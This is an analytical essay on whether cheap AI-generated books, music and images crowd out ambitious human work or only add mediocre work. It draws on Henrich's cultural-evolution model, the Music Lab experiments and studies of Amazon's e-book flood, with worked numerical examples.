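# Does cheap AI-made work crowd out ambitious culture, or only add mediocre work?

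## The claim, its rival and what would decide between them

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video from a short instruction, has made books, songs and pictures almost free to produce. About 100,000 new e-books a month appeared on Amazon between 2020 and 2022, and over 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but they account for only 1–3% of its streams (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

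Observers disagree about what the flood of cheap AI-made work does to culture. On one view, culture advances when people find excellent work and build on it, and the flood weakens that process. On the rival view, the flood adds mediocre work that people can ignore, along with some good work that would not otherwise exist. A version of this disagreement appears in public opinion. In a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, reported in Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026), 54% expected AI to bring more low-quality, generic-sounding music to streaming platforms, and 67% believed it could lead to a loss of creativity in music production. The second belief does not follow from the first, so anyone who thinks that more bad songs mean fewer good ones has to explain how.

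### What became cheap

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter The Roots of Progress, explains the flood by costs in the essay *In defense of slop*. People make a thing when its value exceeds the cost of creating it. A film that costs a hundred million dollars needs a backer, who will try hard not to fund a bad one. When the cost falls, people make works that could never have justified the old expense, and they see little reason to polish a work they spent little on, so volume rises and average quality falls.

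The internet made publishing almost free, and social media made it easier to find an audience, but a person still had to write the book or record the song. The hours people could spend making work therefore limited how much could appear. Generative AI loosens that limit because one person can now make and release many works in the time that one used to take. So the history of cheap publishing is only a partial guide to the effects of generative AI.

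People usually call the result "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) recounts that the word once meant animal feed and refuse, and that users of anonymous web forums in the 2010s applied it to films and other works they thought lazy and homogenised. It then moved to AI-made images. Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) defines slop as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity. Many people now use the word for everything made with AI, but that usage would make all AI-made work bad by definition. It is more useful to define slop narrowly, as low-quality work made in quantity with generative AI.

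Even in the narrow sense, slop is hard to count. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) draws no sharp boundary around it, but lists features that typical slop shares. It looks competent but has little substance, it takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and it suits mass production. Only the first feature concerns quality. Li and Banks analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments about slop and found users defending some AI-made content as good while condemning the rest. The number of AI-made works therefore can't be used as a count of slop.

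### The crowding-out argument

The argument that cheap AI work harms culture depends on selection, the process by which audiences, critics, editors and makers pick out some works and forget the rest. A few of the selected works become exemplars, which are excellent works that later makers study, copy or build on. A work is ambitious if its maker puts in a lot of time, effort or money, and risks failure, to try to match the best work. An ambitious novel can still fail, and a song someone wrote in an afternoon can become an exemplar.

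Several writers each defend a part of the argument. A reconstruction that joins their parts has five premises:

1. Culture advances when people find the best work and build on it.
2. Generative AI adds a great volume of work, little of it excellent.
3. The volume makes excellent work harder to find.
4. AI-made work takes income and attention from human makers, who then leave or aim lower.
5. Makers who rely on AI produce works that are more alike, so selection has less to choose from.

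Premise 2 alone does not establish any harm, since adding mediocre books to a shelf doesn't remove the good ones. Premises 3, 4 and 5 each describe a separate way that a greater volume of work could cause harm: people miss good work, fewer people make it, or the range of work narrows. The argument needs only one of these to be real, but the resulting harm must also be large enough to outweigh whatever good work AI adds.

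A market model in Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, connects the difficulty of recognising good work to the departure of the people who make it. Cao divides works into those that rest on long human learning, with value *q_H*, and those that do not, with a lower value *q_L*. An editor or buyer can inspect a work to find out which kind it is. Inspection costs *c* and has a reliability *g* between 0 and 1, so it is worth doing only when

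*g* × (*q_H* − *q_L*) ≥ *c*.

Suppose that the two kinds of work are worth 10 and 2, and that inspection has a reliability of 0.5. Inspection then brings an expected gain of 4, and nobody will inspect if it costs 5. Buyers who do not inspect pay every maker the average value of the pool, which is

λ*q_H* + (1 − λ)*q_L*,

where λ is the share of works that rest on long learning. If that share is one half, the average is 6, and a skilled maker whose costs are 5 can carry on. If cheap work pushes the share down to one quarter, the average is 4 and the skilled maker loses money. As skilled makers leave, the average falls again and more of them follow. Economists call this adverse selection.

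The model may not fit culture well. Much of Cao's evidence comes from scientific publishing, legal practice and software security, where an evaluator must judge each item on its content. A reader choosing a novel can more easily go by the author's name, a review or a friend's advice. The model fits better on platforms that pay by views or watch time, because the payment does not depend on how the work was made. It also poses a problem for the crowding-out view, because buyers stop inspecting when the gap in value is small, and a small gap means that each buyer loses little by getting the cheaper work. Serious harm would then have to come later, from the loss of skills needed for future exemplars.

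*A note on the threat to art from AI* (Bertram, 2026), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, discusses that later loss. Bertram starts from Karl Marx's contrast between John Milton, who wrote *Paradise Lost* because it was in his nature, and the "literary proletarian of Leipzig", who turned out reference books for pay. Bertram argues that AI threatens great art even though it can replace only the hack and not Milton. Great artists mostly come out of a community of other producers, critics, dealers, suppliers and teachers, and art schools stay open because they also train the many students who never become artists. In Bertram's view, if AI removes the ordinary paid work, this community shrinks and fewer great artists emerge from it.

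One of Bertram's readers added that people learn by doing in the paid, imperfect middle of a profession, so losing it would remove their apprenticeship. Another, a hobbyist who draws webcomics, answered that thousands of webcomic authors, writers and musicians create even though they were never going to earn anything, with or without AI. The harm therefore depends on how many years of paid practice it takes to excel in a given art. Feature films and orchestral music probably require more than poetry does.

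Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, built a simulation that links the first premise to the fifth. In each round, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person within reach. Most fall short, but a few surpass the person they copied and become the people others copy in the next round, so progress depends on those few rather than on the average learner. The researchers assumed that AI help raises the average result and narrows the spread around it. They compared a population that let AI produce most of the work with one that took AI's advice but produced the work itself. The population that handed over the work did better at first, but the other overtook it after 18 rounds. Individuals still gained by handing over the work, so the habit spread. The slowdown follows from the assumed narrowing of results, and only evidence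 about real writers, musicians and artists can show whether AI narrows them that much.

### The rival view

Crawford accepts that most of the new work is poor and regards slop as a by-product of something valuable. Nobody can reliably predict which works will turn out well. Hollywood films flop, and twelve publishers rejected *Harry Potter*. Lower production costs allow more experiments and weaken gatekeepers such as editors and producers, whose blind spots may have kept good books from appearing. More people can start, and they can keep going longer before finding an audience. Crawford's own writing had about 50 subscribers for two and a half years and now has over 50,000. Low costs also free makers from having to please a large audience or earn a safe return, pressures that Crawford blames for Hollywood's many sequels and remakes.

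Most of these examples come from the earlier fall in publishing costs. A blogger who writes for 50 readers for two years saves on printing but still does two years of writing, and the skill gained in that time may explain much of the later success. The examples don't show whether someone who generates essays in minutes would improve in the same way. Crawford's optimism is also conditional. He calls for better discovery tools and more conscious choices by audiences, and so concedes that excellent work could become hard to find without them.

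Some readers of the essay agreed that it helps when a newcomer needs less money to begin. But they objected that AI also lets people capture large amounts of attention with very little effort, so low-effort videos crowd the same feeds in which a careful newcomer has to be noticed. One reader described a channel with perhaps a thousand AI-made videos, nearly all of them failures, on which an occasional hit made the whole effort profitable. This channel is also an example of mass experimentation, but it was searching for whatever people would click on. More attempts improve the best work only if the process that chooses among them rewards quality.

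Defenders of the rival view can also point to the long history of cheap culture. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* describes Grub Street, the London district where poor writers produced pamphlets and sensational stories in the early 1700s, and where Samuel Johnson made an early living. By 1908, some 8,000 five-cent cinemas in the United States were showing films non-stop, and the demand for rubbish to fill them built the industry's infrastructure. Francis Ford Coppola and Martin Scorsese later trained on cheap B-movies. These cases show that a lot of poor work can precede great work. But people made the poor work in each case, and some learned their craft by doing so. Bertram fears that AI will take over the work that serves this purpose.

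Kommers and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that people want more content than human makers can supply because much of it would interest too few people to repay the cost of making it. A video made for one family displaces no film-maker if nobody would have paid a film-maker to produce it. AI-made work crowds out human work only if audiences spend time or money on it that they would otherwise have spent on human work. Kommers and colleagues also warn against trusting present judgements of quality. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Tin Pan Alley songs and Norman Rockwell's pictures as kitsch, and many people now value both.

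### What crowding out can mean

AI-made work crowds out human-made work when it reduces how much of it is made, or the attention, income or effort behind it. Attention can fall before output does. If people spend an hour a day on AI-made videos that they used to spend on human ones, human makers lose viewers even if they release as much as before. Makers may also earn less, and then produce less or quit. A fall in effort is the hardest to observe because the makers stay. They may even release more while putting less effort into each work and taking fewer risks, so the number of new titles would rise while ambitious work declined.

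Average revenue per book can fall even when no established author loses income. If 100 books earn $10 each and 200 new ones earn $1 each, the average drops from $10 to $4. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) avoids this problem by looking separately at books with no detected AI text, and finds that revenue per book fell among them too. This fall is an example of dilution, in which each work gets less revenue or attention because the number of works grows faster than demand. It is evidence of lost income, but it doesn't show whether authors went on to write fewer or less ambitious books.

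The human share of output can fall without humans producing less. If human authors keep releasing 100,000 books a month while the total grows from 100,000 to 300,000, their share drops to a third. Something close to this has happened among established authors. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that books containing AI text made up more than half of releases in 2025, yet previously active authors kept their output of non-AI books stable. This is evidence against an early exodus, though it doesn't show how many people decided never to start writing. The share still matters to readers who browse for good work, but much less to readers who follow authors they already know.

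### What each view predicts

The two views agree on more than their advocates sometimes suggest.

| | Crowding-out view | Rival view |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new works | Rises, while human-made work eventually falls | Rises, while human-made work holds steady or grows |
| Average quality | Falls | Falls |
| Quality of the best new works | Stalls or falls, perhaps after a delay | Rises, or at least does not fall |

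An increase in poor books is therefore not evidence for either side, and neither is the decline in average ratings and sales ranks that Reimers and Waldfogel report. Suppose 1,000 novels appear in a year, 10 of them excellent, and AI adds 9,000 more, 5 of them excellent. The excellent share drops from 1% to 0.15%, but readers have 15 excellent novels instead of 10. Now suppose competition also drives out human novelists, good and bad alike. If they still write 800 novels, 8 of them excellent, readers have 13 excellent novels in total and are still better off. If they write only 400, 4 of them excellent, the total falls to 9 and readers are worse off.

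Even good data on the best new works would be hard to interpret. Today's leading novelists and musicians trained before generative AI existed, so a loss of apprenticeship might not show for a decade or more, and strong work in the meantime would not refute Bertram. There may also be excellent works that nobody finds, and these cannot serve as exemplars. The data should also be compared with the culture that would have existed without AI, which nobody can observe directly. But researchers can study separately whether people still recognise good work and whether makers still have reason to attempt it. *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) presents a mathematical model of competition for limited attention, in which high-quality work lasts only where audiences can tell good from bad and high effort is still rewarded.

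## Does culture advance by finding and building on its best work?

The first premise of the crowding-out argument closely matches the anthropological theory of cumulative cultural evolution, in which people inherit a technique, improve it a little and pass on the improved version, so that later generations can do things that nobody could have worked out alone. *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) gives the example of stone tools. People began with simple flaking, and generations of small changes led to weapons that combined many materials and took a long sequence of steps to make.

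Culture advances in three steps. People make different versions of a thing (variation), they prefer some versions to others (selection), and learners pick up how to make the preferred ones (transmission). Progress stops if any step fails. If all potters make the same pot, nobody has a better one to copy. If learners choose a potter at random, a better pot spreads no faster than a worse one. If nobody can learn the better technique, it is lost when its inventor dies. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) observes that AI now has a part in all three steps. Generative models make new works, recommender systems choose what people see, and chatbots pass on knowledge.

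### How copying the best can raise the average

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built an influential model of the process to explain how a society can lose skills. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) starts from Tasmania, which rising seas separated from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, and the bone tools then disappeared. Henrich proposed that isolation had left learners with too few people to learn from.

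Zhong and colleagues built their simulation of AI use on this model. Each of *N* people has a skill score, and in every round they all copy the person with the highest score. A copier's most likely new score is α below that person's, but scores vary around this value with a spread of β, so a few copiers do better than the person they copied.

To find out whether the average rises, Henrich uses the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology. It splits the change in a population's average into the effect of whom people copy and the effect of what happens during copying. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. On this curve the average lies 0.577β above the most likely value, and the best of *N* people lies, on average, β ln *N* above the average person. Choosing the best person to copy therefore raises the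 average by β ln *N*. Imperfect copying then lowers it by α − 0.577β. Together these give

change in average skill = β ln *N* − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Skill holds steady when the change is zero, which happens when ln *N* = α/β − 0.577. The break-even number of learners is therefore

*N*\* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

For a craft with α = 7 and β = 1, the number of learners needed is exp(6.423), or about 616. With 1,000 learners the average rises by about 0.5 in each round, and with 400 it falls by about 0.4. The number needed rises steeply as the craft gets harder to copy.

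| α/β | Learners needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800 learners, counting only adults of one sex who were young enough to learn new practices. A population of that size could keep a craft with a ratio of 7 but would gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. The model can therefore explain why Tasmanian stone tools improved slightly while harder crafts disappeared.

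The formula also shows that the spread of results matters more than the number of people. Doubling the learners from 1,000 to 2,000 adds only 0.7 to the gain in each round. But if the spread halves while α stays at 7, the break-even number of learners rises from 616 to about 675,000, because learners who surpass the original become much rarer.

### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. In their reading of the fieldwork, people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, and no study shows a whole population copying its best maker. The link between population size and skill disappears in simulations where learners copy only a parent or only the majority. A shrinking population can also preserve a skill by practising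 it more.

Vaesen and colleagues also found the Tasmanian case weak. In their account, Tasmanians definitely stopped making only one artefact, bone points, which are easily made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six did not.

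Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), replied that many of these studies had counted the wrong population. The theory concerns everyone who shares information, and that group can extend far beyond one tribe or language. They also argued that the fieldwork supports a mixed pattern, in which people first learn from their parents and later switch to someone more successful. Henrich's original paper had already covered such a mixture. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is *p* times as large, but the break-even number stays the same. This result is slightly optimistic because it assumes that copying from parents causes no average loss of skill.

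The reply about connected populations is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Unless researchers can measure the connected population independently, defenders can blame any failed test on a wrong count. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (2022) finds that the effective population can be much smaller than a head count when many people copy one source. The theory's mathematics is better supported. Vaesen's own earlier paper, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), found that Henrich's main result survives when skill follows a bell curve, although a shrinking population then loses somewhat less skill.

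Laboratory experiments have also produced mixed results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), 543 students made paper planes. In the learning chains, each student studied the one, two or four planes that the previous "generation" had made, and then built one. Over eight generations, flight distance increased by 1.21 metres in the chains where students saw one earlier plane. The researchers found no reliable improvement where students saw two or four, even though the best plane in the larger groups initially flew farther.

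Students in all these chains copied the farther-flying planes more closely, as the premise requires. But the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied, and Fay and colleagues suspect that the extra planes overloaded their memory. In two earlier experiments where larger groups did better, participants could see everyone's scores and study only the top scorer's work. So a larger pool seems to help when learners can skip the weak examples, but it may not help when they have to look at everything.

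The first premise depends on learners recognising better work and learning more from it than from the rest, not on larger populations having more complex cultures. The critics' strongest evidence is about population size and prehistoric tools, so it weakens Henrich's account of Tasmania more than it weakens the premise.

### From tools to art

The model must be applied to art with some care. In a later reply to a critic, Henrich (2006) explained that the original paper was written for archaeologists and emphasized technological products. We can measure how far a spear flies, but readers disagree about which of two novels is better, and a single skill score hides that disagreement. Later art also doesn't make earlier art obsolete. It makes more sense to say that an art advances when its makers can do more than their predecessors could, and some of them use that added ability to make excellent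 new works.

The model also treats every departure from the original as an error that occasionally turns out well. In art, some departure is necessary, because copying an admired novel perfectly doesn't produce a second one. The spread of results should therefore matter at least as much in art as in toolmaking. But recording makes art harder to lose than the model suggests. A later generation can return to a symphony's score even if the generation in between learned nothing from it. The skill of composing is easier to lose, because a score doesn't record the years of practice behind it.

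Studies of folk art suggest that some arts need many learners more than others do. In *Cultural complexity and demography* (2017), Acerbi, Kendal and Tehrani compared folktales from European and western Asian populations. Larger populations had more types of tale, perhaps only because they had larger territories or more diligent collectors. Tales of magic from larger populations had slightly fewer narrative building blocks, such as a hero who faces an impossible task. The amount of detail in two well-known tales, including "Little Red Riding Hood", had no clear link to population size. Acerbi and colleagues suggest that small populations can preserve complex stories because the stories appeal to biases that all people share.

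Henrich's formula is consistent with this result if stories are easy to retell. A skill with an α/β ratio of 2 needs only four learners, so almost any village could keep it going. Music follows another pattern. *The role of population size in folk tune complexity* (Street, Eerola and Kendal, 2022) found that popular Irish session tunes with larger communities of players had diversified more, and concluded that the link between population size and complexity differs from one domain to another. The premise that culture advances by finding and building on its best work probably matters most in arts that take years to learn, where a newcomer cannot simply reinvent what the best makers know.

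The string quartet is such an art, and its early history shows composers building on an outstanding model. Joseph Haydn published the six quartets of Opus 33 in 1782. Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart then worked for about two years on a set of six, which he published in 1785 and dedicated to Haydn, calling them the fruit of long and laborious effort. In the 1790s Ludwig van Beethoven copied out music from Mozart's set by hand while preparing to write quartets. The A major quartet in Beethoven's Opus 18 has the same plan as the A major quartet in Mozart's set, with a minuet as the second movement and variations in D major as the third. Beethoven's later quartets moved much further from the model.

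This example includes all three steps. Mozart chose Haydn's quartets as a standard, Beethoven studied Mozart's closely enough to write them out, and both then departed from what they had learned. Expert composers made the important selection, which did not depend on a popular vote. Many more composers tried to learn from Haydn's quartets than are now remembered for it. His pupil Ignaz Pleyel, for example, wrote dozens of quartets that few people play today. This lineage is famous because it succeeded, so we can't tell from it how often composers overlooked equally good models, or how much of musical history followed the same pattern.

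### Why a culture needs useful errors

If progress depends on the few learners who surpass the original, a culture could produce more competent work and still stagnate. The political scientist Henry Farrell makes a similar argument in *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* (2024), which combines the ideas of the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang and the musician Brian Eno.

Chiang argues, in Farrell's summary, that art results from making a great many choices. A story of ten thousand words involves around ten thousand. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes few choices and leaves the rest to the model. The model either uses something like an average of what other people have chosen, which tends to be dull, or imitates an existing style. Chiang also holds that art communicates feeling, which a model doesn't have.

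Farrell thinks the worry about dullness holds even if AI can make art. He draws on an early essay in which Eno describes variety as the total range of what a system can produce. An organism needs variety, within limits, to adapt to changing surroundings. Eno wrote that it matters that you get a thing right and "also that you get it slightly wrong", so that useful deviations can spread. Farrell applies this to culture as a whole. He thinks AI models make plenty of mistakes, but that these are repetitive and rarely suggest anything new.

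His clearest example comes from chess. Researchers trained a model on the games of moderately skilled players, and it played better than any of them. Each player makes idiosyncratic mistakes, but most would recognise a good move, so the model's choices resembled a majority vote that filtered out individual errors. This made its play more competent, but it also removed odd moves, a few of which might have led to new ways of playing. Making the model's choices more random restored variety, but on this evidence it didn't produce useful errors.

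In Henrich's terms, such a tool lowers both α and β. Learners fall less far short of the standard, but their results also vary less. If both halve, the same share of learners surpass the original, but only by half as much, so the break-even population stays at 616 and progress is half as fast. If β shrinks by a larger proportion than α, fewer learners surpass the original, and a culture that was improving can begin to decline, even though its average work looks better at first.

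Farrell's evidence for blandness is thin. It rests largely on even Chiang's critics finding the output boring, and it concerns the models of 2024. He also accepts that some artists use AI more creatively. Not every AI system reproduces an average. Han and colleagues point to AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol and played a highly unconventional 37th move in one of their games. AlphaGo improved through reinforcement learning, trying many moves and strengthening those that led to a win. It could discover useful deviations because every game of Go ends with a clear result. A novel or a song has no such test, so an odd sentence or chord becomes a useful error only if somebody recognises its value.

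### How noisy selection can be

People may be bad at recognizing the best work. Audiences often follow one another, so a work can become famous because it was popular early on. Later creators may then build on the lucky work instead of the best one. This is hard to check in real life because we can't rerun history to see whether the same works would become famous again.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this problem by running several copies of the same market at once. They built a website, Music Lab, where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. The experiment had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among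 eight groups, or "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

All songs started with no downloads, so any difference between the worlds had to come from people's choices. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that could not see download counts. They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, participants in the eight worlds saw the songs in a single column with the most popular at the top, which made other people's choices more conspicuous.

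Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without download counts. A song's share also differed more between worlds than between random halves of that group, so chance differences among listeners could not explain the variation between worlds. The ranked list increased both inequality and unpredictability. Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

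Participants listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, and at least half listened to no more than one. When people listen to so few songs, an early lead could easily determine which songs are heard at all. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and media attention add to it.

A follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested what happens when the popularity figures are false. The researchers inverted the songs' true popularity, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

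These experiments refute a strong version of the premise, in which fame reliably identifies the best work. They weaken, but don't refute, the version that the crowding-out argument needs. Refuting it would require showing that success has almost nothing to do with quality, and Salganik and colleagues found a positive relationship. They also measured quality only by what one group of mostly young listeners chose to download, which can't distinguish an exemplar from a pleasant song. Each person took part only once, whereas critics and musicians return to works over decades and can revise an early verdict. Musicians can also learn from work without relying on its popularity, as Mozart did from Haydn's.

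The damage from noisy selection depends on which works it favours. Suppose 10,000 composers are learning an art with an α/β ratio of 7. If most of them happen to copy an exemplar almost as good as the best, they lose little. Now suppose one in ten finds the best exemplar and the rest copy something much weaker. The best new work will then nearly always come from the 1,000 who found it, and because 1,000 is above the break-even number of 616, the best work will keep improving. If only one in twenty finds it, the 500 who do are too few, and the best new work slowly gets worse.

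## Do more attempts produce better best work?

The rival view is that cheap production will supply more exemplars. If nobody can tell in advance which works will be excellent, people who make three times as many should end up with more that are excellent, even if most of the extra works are poor. Whether this happens depends on the average quality of the extra works and how much their quality varies.

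### Why unpredictable quality makes extra attempts valuable

In *Contracts Between Art and Commerce*, Caves (2003) treats two problems as basic to the creative industries. Makers can't get back what they spend on a work, and they can't predict how much people will value it. Caves calls this unpredictability the "nobody knows" principle (*Film Flopology*, Harvard Magazine). The phrase comes from the screenwriter William Goldman, who wrote that "nobody knows anything" about which films will succeed. Only about one film in ten makes money, and the figures for books and music are similar.

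Economists compare each finished work to a draw from an urn. The maker spends some time and money on it before learning how good it is. If it is bad, the maker loses that time and money, and audiences can mostly ignore the work. A very good work can reach millions of people and influence other makers for decades. Extra attempts can therefore be worth having even when most of them fail.

Suppose a record label can afford to release only three of nine songs. If it judges songs perfectly, it releases the best three, and lower costs would only let it add six worse ones. If its judgement is poor, the best song may be among the six it left out, so the benefit of lower costs is much larger.

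### The case of digital music

Digital technology made songs cheaper to record, promote and sell before generative AI existed. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though the music industry's revenue was falling steeply. In *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018) estimated how much listeners gained from the extra songs.

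They used sales of digital singles in the United States, Canada and 15 European countries to infer each song's appeal. They then forecast the appeal of new American songs in 2011 from facts a label would have known beforehand, such as the artist's earlier sales and genre. The forecasts explained about 32% of the variation in appeal, so most of it remained unpredictable.

Aguiar and Waldfogel measured the benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for the music and what they did pay. They calculated how much surplus would disappear if two-thirds of the 2011 songs had never come out. Removing the songs with the worst forecasts, which high costs would probably have kept off the market, would reduce surplus by $10.09 million, compared with only $0.51 million for removing the songs that sold worst. Because labels could not foresee the hits, the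 extra songs were worth nearly 20 times as much as they would have been if labels had predicted sales perfectly.

This is good evidence that extra attempts can be valuable, but the gain was small compared with the roughly $7 billion that Americans spent on recorded music that year. One reason is that the calculation removed songs from a single year and left listeners all the older music. The 20-to-1 ratio also depends on how well labels can judge a song. A label hears the recording before it decides, so it may predict success better than a forecast based on genre and past sales. If so, the ratio would be smaller.

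The comparison with AI has a more serious weakness. Digital recording and distribution made it cheaper to release a song, but people still composed and performed it, so the extra songs were about as good on average, and about as varied, as earlier ones. Generative AI makes the work itself, and the works it makes may be worse on average or more alike.

### How much the best attempt improves

If the quality of works follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of 1,000 works will be, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 3,000 will be about 3.54 above it. Tripling the number of attempts therefore raises the best work by only 0.3 standard deviations, because works become rare very quickly towards the top of the curve. But it also gives readers three times as many excellent books, whatever level of quality counts as excellent.

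Now suppose that the 2,000 extra works have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. They are somewhat worse than the original works and more alike. The best of them will lie at about

−0.5 + 0.7 × 3.44 = 1.9,

which is far below the best of the original 1,000. The table shows how many works to expect above each level of quality.

| Quality above | Original 1,000 works | 2,000 more of the same kind | 2,000 that are worse and more alike |
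|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 475 |
| 1 | 159 | 317 | 32 |
| 2 | 23 | 46 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |

Adding the worse, more uniform works nearly doubles the number of works that beat the old average. It raises the number above 1 by about a fifth and adds almost nothing at the top, above 2.

The extra works add few exemplars mainly because their quality varies so little. If the 2,000 extra works kept the lower average of −0.5 but varied as much as the originals, about 0.5 of them would score above 3 on average, increasing the number of works at that level by a third. Cheap work can therefore be worse on average and still add exemplars, as long as its quality varies enough.

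Quality may not follow a bell curve. In *The Economics of Book Slop*, a podcast episode, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin suggest that human writing has a "heavy tail", with a few books far better than the rest, and that AI writing may lack one because language models tend towards likely choices. Extra human attempts would then improve the best work more than the table implies. If works twice as good are four times as rare, for example, tripling the number of attempts makes the best one about 1.7 times as good.

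These examples all add works to the original 1,000, but AI-made works could also replace human ones. If competition from AI halves the number of human works to 500, the best of them will lie at about 3.04 instead of 3.24. If AI-made works have an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, it would take more than ten million of them to produce one at 3.24. Replacement would do less harm if AI-made works varied as much as human ones. The best of 5,000 works with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 lies at about 3.18, slightly below the original 3.24, and the 100th best rises from 1.28 to 1.56.

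The rival view therefore needs evidence that AI-made works vary enough for some to be among the best, or that skilled people can use AI to make better works than before. It also depends on human makers continuing to work.

### The flood of e-books

Amazon's e-book market is the best place so far to look for such evidence. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) published the first version of their study in January as *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. Their May revision added direct detection of AI text. The newest version's title replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which better describes what the researchers measured.

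For the May version, the researchers took about 160 random e-books from each of Amazon's 30 categories for every month from 2020 to 2025. These 331,360 books represent about ten million releases. Popular and unpopular categories contributed equal numbers, so the researchers gave more weight to books from categories and months with more releases. To follow authors over time, they also collected all 479,650 books that appeared between 2008 and 2025 in eight small subcategories, including economics and US travel.

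To find AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books from the main sample through a detector made by Pangram Labs. They counted a book as containing AI text unless the detector judged the preview fully human. The detector judged only about 5% of the previews to be partly AI.

The detected share was close to zero for books from 2020 to 2022, rose to 30% during 2023 and passed 60% during 2025. The near-zero share before 2023 suggests that the detector rarely flags human writing as AI. It is less clear how much AI use it misses, since an author can plan a novel with AI and write every sentence alone, or use AI only after the previewed pages. Holloway, in *Economist Graph Shows AI-Generated Books Now Match Human Output*, reports that people in the book trade have argued over how much to trust Pangram's results.

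The growth in releases is also somewhat disputed. FlowingData quotes an article in which Amazon said that its internal figures did not show a tripling, though the company would not share them. The number of ISBNs issued also fell, from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, but people who self-publish e-books often don't use ISBNs, so that count could miss an increase. Pangram's results independently support the totals that Reimers and Waldfogel took from Amazon's search results. If AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, its share of releases would be close to the share that Pangram found.

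The extra books are unevenly spread across genres. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases grew ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and outdoors, and fivefold in self-help. They grew by only about 30% in literature and fiction, and not at all in education and teaching. Literary fiction, where one might hope for exceptional books, has therefore had far fewer extra attempts.

### The middle filled and the top stayed put

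Amazon doesn't publish sales figures for each book, so Reimers and Waldfogel used each book's number of reader ratings instead. They checked this measure against sales estimates for older e-books. The correlation between ratings and sales, both on a logarithmic scale, was nearly 0.4 a month after publication and reached 0.6 after about seven months.

Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To correct for this, the researchers counted ratings in February and April 2026, measured how quickly books of each age were gaining them, and projected each book's total to six years after release. For a book from late 2025, nearly all of that total is a projection.

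The average book published since the start of 2023 gets fewer ratings than the average book published earlier. Books with AI text get about 61% fewer ratings, on average, than other books from the same category and month. Their average star rating is also lower, at about 4.2 against 4.5. Sales ranks from April 2026, which don't depend on whether readers leave ratings, show the same pattern.

Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books released in each category each month by use, then checked whether books at a given rank did better in categories where releases had grown faster. Below rank 600, a 10% increase in releases was associated with about 12% more ratings at the same rank. They found no reliable change among the top 200 books. In the January version of the paper, they reported no change in the top 100 and a gain for the next thousand.

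This pattern resembles the last column of the table above. If the additional books had been as good and as varied as the earlier ones, tripling the number of books would have made the 300th-best book in a category about as popular as the 100th-best used to be, and the top 200 would have improved too.

The improvement is among middle-ranked books, which have modest audiences. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the median book at rank 100 in its category and month sells 686 copies within five years, and the median book at rank 1,000 sells 57, though a few books at the same ranks sell far more. Such a book may help a reader who wants a guide to a small town, but it probably won't change how anyone writes guidebooks.

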